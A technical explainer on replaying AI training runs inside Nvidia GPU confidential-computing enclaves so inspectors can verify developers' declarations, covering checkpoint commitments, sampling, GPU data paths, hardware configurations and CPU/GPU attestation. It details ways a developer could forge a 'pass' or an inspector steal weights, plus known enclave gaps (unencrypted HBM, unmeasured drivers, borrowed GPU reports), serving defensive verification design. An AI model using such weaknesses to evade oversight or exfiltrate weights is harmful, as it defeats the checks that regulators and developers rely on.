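# Replaying AI Training Inside GPU Confidential Computing Enclaves

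## What confidential replay does and whom it protects from whom

Confidential replay is a method for checking how a company or government trained an AI model. The developer declares which data, code and settings it used in the training run. An inspector then reruns parts of the training and compares the results with what the developer recorded during the original run. The rerun and comparison take place inside a protected part of a computer. This is meant to let the inspector find out whether the declaration is true without seeing the model, data or code, and to prevent the developer from tampering with the result.

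Interest in such checks comes from proposals to regulate training itself. A rule might cap the total computation in a run or forbid training on certain biological sequence data. Tests of the finished model measure its abilities but provide little evidence of how it was trained or whether its developer complied. Replaying the training gives more direct evidence of what ran, an observation shared by *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training.

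### Training steps, checkpoints and commitments

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Training adjusts them in small steps. In one training step the graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) take a batch of examples, compute the model's predictions, measure the error, work out in which direction each weight should move to reduce it, and move the weights a little that way. The list of directions is the gradient, and the rule that turns gradients into changes is the optimizer. In symbols, a step is

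θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, gₜ, ηₜ, sₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights before step t, gₜ for the gradient on that step's batch, ηₜ for the learning rate (how far to move) and sₜ for the optimizer state. The optimizer state is the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every single weight.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state at one training step. Developers already save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that replaying training with an optimizer like Adam requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. Without the optimizer state, the first replayed step would differ from the original, and an honest developer would fail the check.

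The last component is the commitment, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. For replay, the fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a few dozen bytes computed from the file. The developer hands over the hash now and the file much later, or never. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, and the developer cannot swap in a different file later because nobody can find a second file with the same hash.

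### The replay, from commitment to verdict

The basic procedure follows the one that Shavit set out.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the training data, their order, the code and the settings, including the random seed.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the inspector a hash of each.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some segments to check. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
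4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a machine that both parties have agreed to use. The machine hashes the files and confirms that they match the commitments.
5. The machine starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of the segment, runs the declared steps on the declared batches, and compares the weights it reaches with those in the next committed checkpoint. It then outputs "pass" or "fail".

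Two runs of the same step on GPUs can round differently, so the comparison has to allow for a small difference. If W is the recorded result and W′ the replayed one, the segment passes when the distance ‖W − W′‖ is below a tolerance ε.

The order of events carries much of the weight here. A developer who could write the whole record after the fact would have easy ways to cheat, such as presenting the finished weights as the "random" starting point of the run, or composing artificial data that pull the weights towards a target chosen in advance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block both by taking the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. They compute the random seed from the data:

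s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a short random number the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. A public generator turns the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated order, so a false dataset will not fit the committed checkpoints. The inspector can recompute s from the hashes of the examples alone, which suits a setting where the examples are secret. The dataset must be complete before training starts (or before each new stage of it), so the scheme does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training material during training.

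Replaying a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Choi and colleagues remark that a government inspector working that way would need as much computing power as all developers combined. The inspector therefore replays only a sample of segments. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, so each segment was an eighteenth of the run. More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed to replay each segment, but a checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep them all until the inspection.

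The chance of catching cheating by replaying a random sample depends on how many segments are false. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is about (1 − f)ⁿ. A 90 percent chance of catching at least one takes 22 replays if one segment in ten is false, and about 230 if one in a hundred is. A developer who joins the end of an undeclared run to the beginning of a declared one needs only one false segment, which random picking will probably miss.

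The inspector therefore wants a way to choose where to look. An abrupt jump in the weights from one checkpoint to the next is a good guide, so Shavit suggests that the developer disclose the distances between checkpoints, with a cryptographic proof that each distance was computed from the two committed files. However, Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would not catch a modest amount of extra data confined to a few segments.

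### Two guarantees at once

The developer wants to keep its weights, training data and code confidential because they are its most valuable property, and a competitor who obtained the weights would have the model. The inspector wants integrity, meaning a verdict the developer cannot falsify.

Confidentiality and verification are each easy to achieve alone. A developer that reran the segments in its own data centre and reported the result would keep its secrets, but the inspector would have to take its word for it. An inspector who received all the files could be sure of the result, but the developer would have revealed its secrets. Choi and colleagues chose the second arrangement, assuming that the inspector will not disclose the secrets, and left confidentiality to later work. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to control access to training data, has the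 same problem. The developer may hand over its checkpoints in encrypted form, but whoever checks them has to decrypt them first, so the proposal relies on legal duties of secrecy. Such duties may be enough between a regulator and a domestic company, but they would offer little protection between rival states.

The two aims also conflict, most plainly over the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose "training" program computes no gradients and just overwrites the weights with the expected values, which the developer has hidden in the data. A replay of that program would match the record perfectly. An inspector who could read the code might spot the trick at once, but one who isn't allowed to read it has to rely on automatic checks, such as whether the program has the structure of gradient descent.

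Zero-knowledge proofs show that a computation ran correctly and reveal nothing else, so in principle they would give both guarantees without trusted hardware. But Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that a proof of full training would take too much computation to be practical for models of this type. They instead prove how well a committed checkpoint scores on text that the auditor picks afterwards, which does not show how the developer trained it.

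### Why a replay asks more of the hardware than cloud computing does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes two properties of a TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read it. The TEE also keeps a cryptographic measurement of the code and data loaded into it. A signed report of that measurement, called an attestation, lets an outsider check what is running.

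Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the attached GPUs. The confidential virtual machine and its GPUs form the enclave in which a replay runs.

The usual customer for confidential computing is someone renting a computer. For example, a hospital might want to train a model on patient records using a cloud company's GPUs without letting the company's staff read the records. The hospital supplies the data and code and needs the result, so it has no reason to falsify anything and worries only about the operator of the machine.

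In a replay, the developer under suspicion supplies the data and the code. A developer that has made a false declaration wants the replay to confirm it, and the inspector, or someone on the inspector's staff, may want a copy of the weights. Either side may own the machine.

| Arrangement | Who holds the machine | What the holder would gain by breaking the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud use | A cloud company | A look at the customer's data |
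| Replay at the developer's site | The developer | A false "pass" |
| Replay at the inspector's site | The inspector | A copy of the weights, data and code |

Baker and colleagues draw the same distinction between the common use of confidential computing, which is hiding a computation from a cloud provider, and the multi-party use, in which several parties hand over encrypted data that only one agreed program can decrypt. A replay needs the multi-party use. All the parties can study the program beforehand, and the developer will especially want to, because the inspector's checking code runs next to the weights and could leak them. Limiting the program's output to "pass" or "fail" leaves little room for such a leak.

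Physical possession matters because a TEE is weakest against someone who can open the case. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally understand that unlimited physical access to a chip is enough to undermine its attestation. A cloud company that attacked its own customers would risk its business, but a state hiding a forbidden training run or hoping to steal a rival's best model may think the attempt worth the money.

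### Where the proposal came from

The core of confidential replay comes from "proof of learning", which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. The true owner can produce the intermediate checkpoints, and a judge can replay the training between them. The method was designed to catch a thief with less computing power than the original training took. In 2023 Shavit applied the idea to arms control, where the cheat is the developer, who knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training.

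Replay was one part of a larger design. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally record a hash of the weights in memory, and inspectors would visit a random sample of chips. For every hash the inspectors found, the developer would have to produce a transcript, a record of the training that led to it. Transcripts would be checked on a trusted cluster, a separate set of machines that both sides have secured and that has no outside connection. Choi and colleagues then worked on the transcript itself and on ways to expose a forged one.

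Two longer reports discuss replay alongside other means of verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It includes partial re-running of declared workloads in a data centre that all parties trust, and calls such a facility "a tall order". It proposes TEEs for evaluating finished models rather than for replay. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, name a trusted cluster and confidential computing as options for replay. They mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic, so the multi-party use has at least been tried. They also doubt that the security features of current AI chips would hold against a determined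 state.

### Whether anyone has to do this

No law or international agreement in force in late 2026 appears to require such a replay. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom in April and found that all three rely on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Three of them, including those by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, involve rerunning declared workloads.

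For now, a developer that submits to a replay does so voluntarily, and diplomacy has not yet changed that. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In November they reached an understanding on human control of military AI but did not explain how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers from the same month, still treats verification between the two countries as a possibility to explore.

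### The order of the work

Confidential replay requires hardware with a protected mode, which only some GPUs and servers offer, and only in some configurations. Both parties first use attestation to check that the enclave is genuine and runs the agreed program. The developer releases the keys that decrypt its files only after this check. The segment being replayed must fit into the protected memory along with its optimizer state. Encryption slows the work, so the parties need to estimate the time before they decide how many segments to replay. A large model will not fit on one server, so they also need to consider who can read or alter the data that passes between machines. After the replay, the enclave compares the weights and signs the verdict. How much to trust the signature depends on which attacks have worked against this hardware and whose building housed the machine.

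## Choosing a protected GPU configuration

Nvidia sells confidential computing on single GPUs and eight-GPU servers, and has announced it for a 72-GPU rack. The versions on sale protect the connection between CPU and GPU in the same way, and differ mainly in whether they encrypt data sent between GPUs. This difference matters to a replay because one of the parties may own the building where the machine is kept.

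### The path of a training batch

A batch of training examples starts in the memory of the confidential virtual machine and has to reach the GPU's compute cores. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of this route on an H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the first to offer confidential computing. They use "host" to mean everything outside the virtual machine that the physical machine's owner controls, including the main operating system and the hypervisor.

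1. The program in the virtual machine holds the batch in private memory, which the CPU encrypts with a key unique to that virtual machine.
2. The CPU does not let the GPU read private memory. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the batch with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a staging area that the host and the GPU can both read.
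3. The GPU's copy engine, a circuit for moving data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts them and stores them in the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory closed to the host.
5. The compute cores read the batch as plaintext and run the training step.

Results return by the same route. The copy engine encrypts them as they leave the protected region, and the driver decrypts them inside the virtual machine.

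The cipher on the PCIe leg is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper. It turns a plaintext P into a ciphertext C and a short tag T:

(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, IV, P)

K is the shared key and IV is a number that changes with every message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ, so the host cannot alter a batch in transit without causing an error. Each end also keeps its own count of the IV. If the host records a valid message and resends it later, the receiver's count has advanced and the check fails. A developer who runs the host therefore cannot send the GPU an old batch in place of the declared one.

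Linux has its own general-purpose bounce buffer, SWIOTLB, and sources differ on whether GPU traffic uses it. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) gives SWIOTLB as an example of the staging area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) settles this with measurements on the B200, a GPU of the newer Blackwell generation. SWIOTLB carried only disk and network traffic, and the GPU used separate buffers that Nvidia's driver manages. While the GPU sent 8.25 GiB back to the CPU, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, or about half a megabyte per call, which is the size of the driver's buffer.

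In a replay, a checkpoint passes through the Linux buffer on its way from disk or network, then through the driver's buffer on its way to the GPU. The Linux buffer copies data without encrypting it, so the developer's files need their own encryption before they reach the machine, and the program must decrypt them only in private memory.

Gu and colleagues found that the host can still read unencrypted headers and queue positions in the messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor. An attacker on the host could change the queue positions to reorder, repeat or drop messages, but could not forge their contents. The duration of some transfers also reveals roughly how large they are.

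It is harder to confirm that the batch itself is protected, because CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, sends it through a part of the driver whose source code Nvidia does not publish. Gu and colleagues saw this part fetch encryption keys and inferred that it uses them as steps 2 to 4 describe. The decryption calls that Asad and Grunseid counted support the inference for data leaving the GPU, but they set out to measure speed, not to test security.

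### Plaintext inside the GPU

Once the batch arrives, GPU memory holds it as plaintext, along with the weights and the optimizer state. In its introduction to confidential computing on the H100, Nvidia states that the compute engines run on plaintext and that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "is not encrypted". Verma and Drean describe Blackwell's HBM the same way. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for smaller servers, is an exception. Its memory chips sit outside the GPU package, and it encrypts the traffic to them, according to Nvidia's August release notes (2025). Some descriptions of GPU memory are imprecise, such as Asad and Grunseid's, which lists it among the places where weights stay encrypted.

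Nvidia leaves HBM unencrypted because the memory shares a sealed package with the processor. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe connections inside, which would likely destroy the chip. Nvidia considers such sophisticated physical attacks out of scope for confidential computing. It promises protection against "basic" ones, such as inserting a device into the PCIe connection to record traffic.

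Access controls prevent everyone else from reading the plaintext. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers, small memory cells that software uses to configure the chip. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading an H100's entire 16 MB register window four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 0.02 percent did, or 1,042 reads. Nvidia has not published what most of the remaining registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why they must stay accessible.

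The GPU also restricts its own compute cores. Once a core has accessed the protected region, any attempt to reach unprotected memory causes a fault. A buggy or malicious GPU program therefore cannot simply write the weights where the host could read them. Data can leave only through the copy engine, which encrypts it for the virtual machine.

### How the GPU enters confidential mode

Whoever runs the host turns the protection on. The start-up goes as follows.

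1. The host sets the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU stores the setting, which takes effect only after the reset.
2. The GPU's firmware, the software built into the device, wipes its memory and raises the firewall. Only then does it open the PCIe connection.
3. A security processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the control processor and starts it.
4. The driver in the virtual machine and the control processor agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties can create a shared key while others listen. They derive all the session keys from this secret. An H100 has 32 for its copy engines alone, with separate keys for each direction.
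5. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and marks the GPU as ready. CUDA programs can then run.

Three small processors on the GPU share this work. The Foundation Security Processor performs the signature check in step 3. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and takes part in the key exchange. The Secure Processor, or SEC2, verifies signed commands and wipes memory that programs have released. Nvidia said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor sets confidential mode and handles attestation, but its patents assign those jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. For a replay between rivals, it matters more that Nvidia publishes little of this firmware, so both parties have to trust the company. That may be difficult for a government that regards the United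 States as an adversary.

The owner of the machine can also turn confidential mode off, but only by resetting the GPU. This destroys the keys and clears the memory, so the owner can't get the weights this way. However, confidential computing can't force a host to run the job, so an owner who fears a "fail" can still cut the power before the replay finishes. The parties therefore need a rule for replays that stop early.

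Nvidia also provides a mode called DevTools, which turns the performance counters back on so that programmers can find bottlenecks. The GPU still encrypts its traffic in this mode, but the counters could reveal what the program is doing. A replay program can easily accept this mode by mistake because the GPU starts with its ready flag already set. Attestation fails in DevTools mode, so a replay program should rely on the attestation result and never on the flag alone.

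### Functions lost in confidential mode

Most existing programs run unchanged in confidential mode, a feature Nvidia advertises, but training code often uses functions that the mode removes. A developer should therefore test its code in the enclave before an inspection.

Profiling is unavailable because its counters could leak information about the protected program. CUDA's event timer, which times work on the GPU, is also unsupported, and Asad and Grunseid found that it can return negative durations. This can affect a replay because some training software times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest. With a broken timer, the replay may pick a different version from the original run, and that version may round differently. A developer can avoid this by recording the versions chosen during training and using the same ones in the replay.

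Direct memory access is also restricted. The GPU can fetch data only from the shared buffers, and a program can no longer register its own memory for the GPU to read. GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write straight into GPU memory, does not work either, so data from another server has to take the longer route through the CPU. A newer standard called TDISP is meant to give devices direct access to a virtual machine's protected memory.

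The last loss is multicast, a feature of the switches that connect GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, the GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU link, and chips called NVSwitch join the links together. During training, the GPUs repeatedly add up their gradients so that all of them apply the same update. NVSwitch can normally help by using multicast, which sends data to several GPUs at once and allows the switch to do the adding. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast on Blackwell. Link encryption could explain this, because a switch cannot add encrypted numbers, but Nvidia's release notes list the same multicast functions as unsupported on protected Hopper servers, where the links carry plaintext and encryption cannot be the reason.

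Without multicast, the GPUs add the gradients themselves. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). If the switches added the gradients in the original run, even a correct replay may differ from the record. A developer who expects an inspection can turn off in-switch addition during training, though this makes training somewhat slower. Otherwise, the tolerance ε has to allow for the difference.

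### The configurations and what has shipped

| Configuration | Traffic between GPUs | NVSwitch | CPU | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | None | Not used | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | General release since February 2024 |
| Eight H100s or H200s ("protected PCIe") | Plaintext | Trusted and attested; no multicast | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP | General release by August 2025 |
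| Up to eight B200s or B300s | Encrypted | Need not be trusted; no multicast | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV-SNP; the published tests used Intel | In use by June 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | Effect on multicast unclear | 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs, part of the rack | Announced in January 2026; deliveries unclear |

Protected PCIe encrypts only the PCIe connection. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance, according to its announcement of the general release. To compensate, the mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

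Blackwell has encryption hardware on its NVLink connections, but software support arrived later than some of Nvidia's documents suggest. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper describes encrypted servers with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the release notes from the same month list support for only one B200 per virtual machine. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption with driver version 590. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had tested eight B200s, and Verma and Drean eight B300s, all with version 595. Nvidia now lists both models as supporting confidential computing on up to eight GPUs.

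Anyone buying hardware for a replay should therefore rely on the release notes for the exact driver and GPU. The same caution applies to Vera Rubin. *Confidential AI Solutions*, an NVIDIA product page, describes the Vera Rubin rack as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported at the announcement that the rack encrypts every bus. But no published test appears to show this working on a delivered rack, so the parties should not yet design an inspection that depends on it.

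Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, and only recommend the stronger SEV-SNP. A replay on an AMD CPU should require SEV-SNP, because plain SEV encrypts memory but does not reliably stop the host from tampering with it. For the host's Linux kernel, the August 2025 release notes specify version 6.11 or later for AMD and a modified version 6.12 for Intel.

Alternatives to Nvidia are scarce. Gu and colleagues call Nvidia's confidential computing system the first commercial one for GPUs and cite research on protected versions of two other kinds of AI chip: IPUs, designed by the British company Graphcore, and neural processing units (NPUs). AMD makes AI GPUs as well as CPUs, and its Helios rack competes with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but it is unclear whether Helios protects the GPUs and their links as well as Vera Rubin does. Another maker's chip would also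 be poorly suited to replaying a training run done on Nvidia hardware, because it would round calculations differently.

### Which configuration suits which replay

A single GPU is the safest choice if the segment fits on it. No data passes between GPUs, so there are no links between them to tap, and the loss of multicast doesn't matter. Since August 2025, Nvidia has supported several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU, so an eight-GPU server can replay up to eight small segments at once in separate enclaves. Each segment's weights, optimizer state and everything else must fit in one GPU's memory, which is only 80 GB on an H100.

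For larger models on Hopper, the parties have to accept unencrypted links between GPUs, which someone with physical access to the server could in principle tap. Gradients cross NVLink at every training step, and so do the weights if the training code divides them among the GPUs. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who intercepts traffic at the switches or along the links may be able to read or change it. They did not test this attack because their machine supported only one confidential GPU.

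Such a tap would need hardware, since the host's software should have no access to GPUs and switches that belong to the virtual machine. It would also be difficult to install, because the links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second and run through the circuit board that joins the GPUs rather than through a cable that someone could unplug.

The danger is greater when the inspector holds the machine. An inspector could steal the model by recording the links until all the weights have crossed them once, which may take only a single training step. A developer who wanted a false "pass" would have to alter the traffic during the replay, precisely enough that the final weights fell within the tolerance. As far as the links are concerned, Protected PCIe is therefore easier to accept at the developer's site than at the inspector's.

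Protected PCIe also has practical limits. It works only on air-cooled Nvidia HGX servers with eight GPUs and four switches, and a job that needs two GPUs still occupies all eight. The training code has to use NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. The mode also cannot replace its encryption keys during a session. If a key runs out of IVs, the program crashes, so Nvidia advises restarting the virtual machine to obtain new keys. The natural time to restart is between segments.

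Blackwell encrypts traffic on the links, so a device tapping them would record only ciphertext, and the parties would not have to trust the switches. If the original run used Blackwell GPUs, an eight-GPU Blackwell server is the obvious choice.

The decision is harder for a model trained on Hopper. Replaying it on Blackwell protects the links between GPUs, but the two generations can carry out the same calculation differently, so the weights may differ more than they would on matching hardware. The inspector would then have to widen the tolerance, which makes it easier for a false declaration to pass. Replaying on Hopper allows a narrower tolerance but leaves the links exposed. When the segment is too large for one GPU, the parties should probably use Hopper if they can jointly guard the server during the replay, and consider Blackwell if they cannot.

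## Checking attestation and releasing the decryption keys

The developer has to check the enclave's attestation before releasing the keys to its files, and the inspector has to check it before believing the verdict. The CPU and the GPUs produce separate evidence, signed with separate keys, and a GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU, so the parties have to establish that connection themselves.

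### From source code to keys

1. The parties review the replay program and agree on a virtual machine image, the file that holds the operating system, the drivers and the program. Each party builds the image itself, and they compare hashes.
2. The developer enters the agreed measurements in its key server, the computer that holds the keys to the checkpoint, data and training code.
3. The operator starts the virtual machine, and the CPU measures what it loads.
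4. The key server and the inspector each send a challenge, a random number that they have never used before. The virtual machine hashes the two together, so one set of evidence can serve both parties.
5. Each GPU signs a report containing the combined challenge and measurements of its firmware.
6. The virtual machine obtains a signed quote from the CPU. The quote contains the virtual machine's measurements and a hash of the GPU reports.
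7. The key server and the inspector check the quote and the reports.
8. If the developer's checks succeed, the key server encrypts the keys for this virtual machine alone and sends them. The program decrypts the files, compares their hashes with the commitments and starts the replay.

The CPU quote can also come before the GPU reports, but then it cannot include them.

Nvidia recommends a similar order to companies that install a secret model on a customer's machines. The model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service checks the evidence before the model can run. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the image's hash before the service releases a production key, and the image allows neither remote login nor an administrator's shell. The tests for that configuration include releasing a test key. A replay would also benefit from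 a rehearsal with a test key and dummy files, since this exposes most faults before any secret is at risk.

### Building an image that both parties can identify

A measurement is a hash, so it is useful only to someone who knows which image produces it. Chutes' *I Built an Open Source TEE Stack for Confidential GPU Compute* criticises services that attest a virtual machine but give outsiders no way to find out what it contains.

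The parties can solve this with a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same image, byte for byte. Ordinary builds rarely do this, because compilers and packaging tools insert dates, file paths and random identifiers. The parties have to hold these constant and use the same version of every tool and library. If each party then builds the image and their hashes match, neither has to trust an image that the other built.

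Intel's TDX records the measurement in several 48-byte registers. One covers the virtual machine's initial contents. Four more cover components that load later, and each new component changes the register like this:

R′ = SHA384(R ∥ h)

R is the old value, h is the hash of the component, and ∥ joins the two. Changing any component, or the order in which they load, changes the final value.

The image must also contain the right Nvidia driver, because the GPU does not check it. A user on Nvidia's developer forum reported that GPU attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). According to the reply, the "driver" measurement covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. Unless something else covers the driver, this is a serious gap, because the driver holds the keys that protect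 all traffic to the GPU. The user concluded that the CPU's measurement has to cover the driver, for example through dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a single hash. The parties can put that hash in the part of the image that the CPU measures.

### The CPU's quote

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a TDX virtual machine gets a quote. The virtual machine asks the TDX module, Intel's protected software on the CPU, for a report. It then passes the report through the host to the quoting enclave, a small protected program on the same machine that holds a signing key. The host cannot change the report unnoticed, because the CPU attaches a keyed checksum. The quoting enclave signs the report and returns it as a quote. AMD's SEV-SNP also ties the measurement taken at launch to a signing key rooted in the hardware, according to *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected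 virtual machines in large numbers.

After verifying the signature, a checker must also examine the attestation results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a common format for the results of a combined CPU and GPU check and lists the fields that a checker should read. One field shows whether the virtual machine runs in debug mode, which lets the host read its private memory. Another shows how the CPU's firmware compares with the versions that Intel considers secure.

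The draft's sample result has an overall status of "affirming", the favourable outcome, even though the CPU's firmware status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories attached. A key server that checked only the overall status would release the keys to a machine with known weaknesses.

### The GPU's certificates and report

A GPU proves its identity with a chain of five certificates. Each certificate contains a public key and is signed by the holder of the key above it in the chain. Gu and colleagues traced the chain on an H100.

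| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's certificate authority | A trusted local copy |
| Model | The GPU model | Nvidia's driver |
| Provisioner | The authority that issues identities to individual GPUs | Nvidia's driver |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | The GPU |
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU |

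The private key behind the device identity certificate is unique to the GPU. Nvidia burns it into fuses on the chip during manufacture, and no software outside the GPU's security processor can read it. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The driver can also supply a root certificate, but the checker replaces it with a local copy because a compromised driver could supply a false one.

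The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of part of the firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The checker uses these versions to fetch the matching reference files, called Reference Integrity Manifests, from Nvidia. Each manifest lists the acceptable hashes and has its own certificate chain. If any hash in the report doesn't match the manifests, the GPU is not in the expected state.

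A certificate can be valid and still belong to a GPU whose key has leaked. The checker therefore asks Nvidia for each certificate's current status through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Nvidia's software does this for the reference files' certificates as well as the GPU's.

### How firmly a GPU report belongs to a virtual machine

The GPU report that Gu and colleagues describe contains no field for the virtual machine's identity. It shows that a genuine GPU with particular firmware answered a particular challenge, but on its own it does not show that this GPU will run the replay.

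Software can add a link. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which concerns renting computers from strangers, the virtual machine collects the GPU evidence first and embeds it in the CPU's quote. TDX leaves 64 bytes of the quote for the virtual machine to fill. That is too small for several reports but exactly fits a SHA-512 hash, so a replay program could use

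D = SHA512(c ∥ p ∥ G₁ ∥ … ∥ Gₘ)

where c is the combined challenge, p is a public key that the virtual machine has just created, and G₁ to Gₘ are the GPU reports. Anyone who has these items can recompute D and compare it with the quote.

The hash shows that the measured program held those reports when it requested the quote. The program and the driver determine whether the reports came from the GPUs that do the work, which is another reason for the CPU to measure both. The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU, which follows an industry standard called SPDM, then helps keep the driver connected to the same GPU. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, argue that the session ties all later traffic to the attested GPU, though they do not analyze physical swapping of GPUs.

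A host that swapped the GPU for another would lose the session, because the new GPU lacks the keys. Nvidia's operations guide says a GPU cannot start a second session until a reset has wiped it. The same rule can interrupt an honest replay, because the session keys disappear if the driver shuts down between two jobs. The guide therefore describes a "persistence mode" that keeps the driver loaded.

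All of this assumes that the CPU's quote is genuine, so the GPU's evidence is only as reliable as the CPU's. An attacker who can forge quotes can write any value of D into them, including one computed from the report of a GPU in another building. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the TEE.fail attack "borrowed" a valid GPU report in this way.

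Later software does not appear to have changed this. Kostal and colleagues propose a format with an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". They kept the field unchanged in their July 2026 revision. It records the checker's conclusion and adds nothing to the GPU's report.

TDISP, the standard for giving devices direct access to protected memory, may provide a stronger link. A trusted component on the CPU side would authenticate the GPU and check its measurements before the virtual machine admits it. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link and authenticating devices in February 2026. However, Nvidia's release notes for driver 590 still list only transfers through bounce buffers.

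### What a fresh challenge prevents

Suppose a machine runs the agreed image on Monday, and the host saves the quote and GPU reports. On Tuesday, the host starts a modified image that copies the weights to disk, and sends Monday's evidence to the key server. The server refuses to release the keys because the evidence contains Monday's challenge number instead of Tuesday's. Without the challenge, the server would release them, since every signature is valid.

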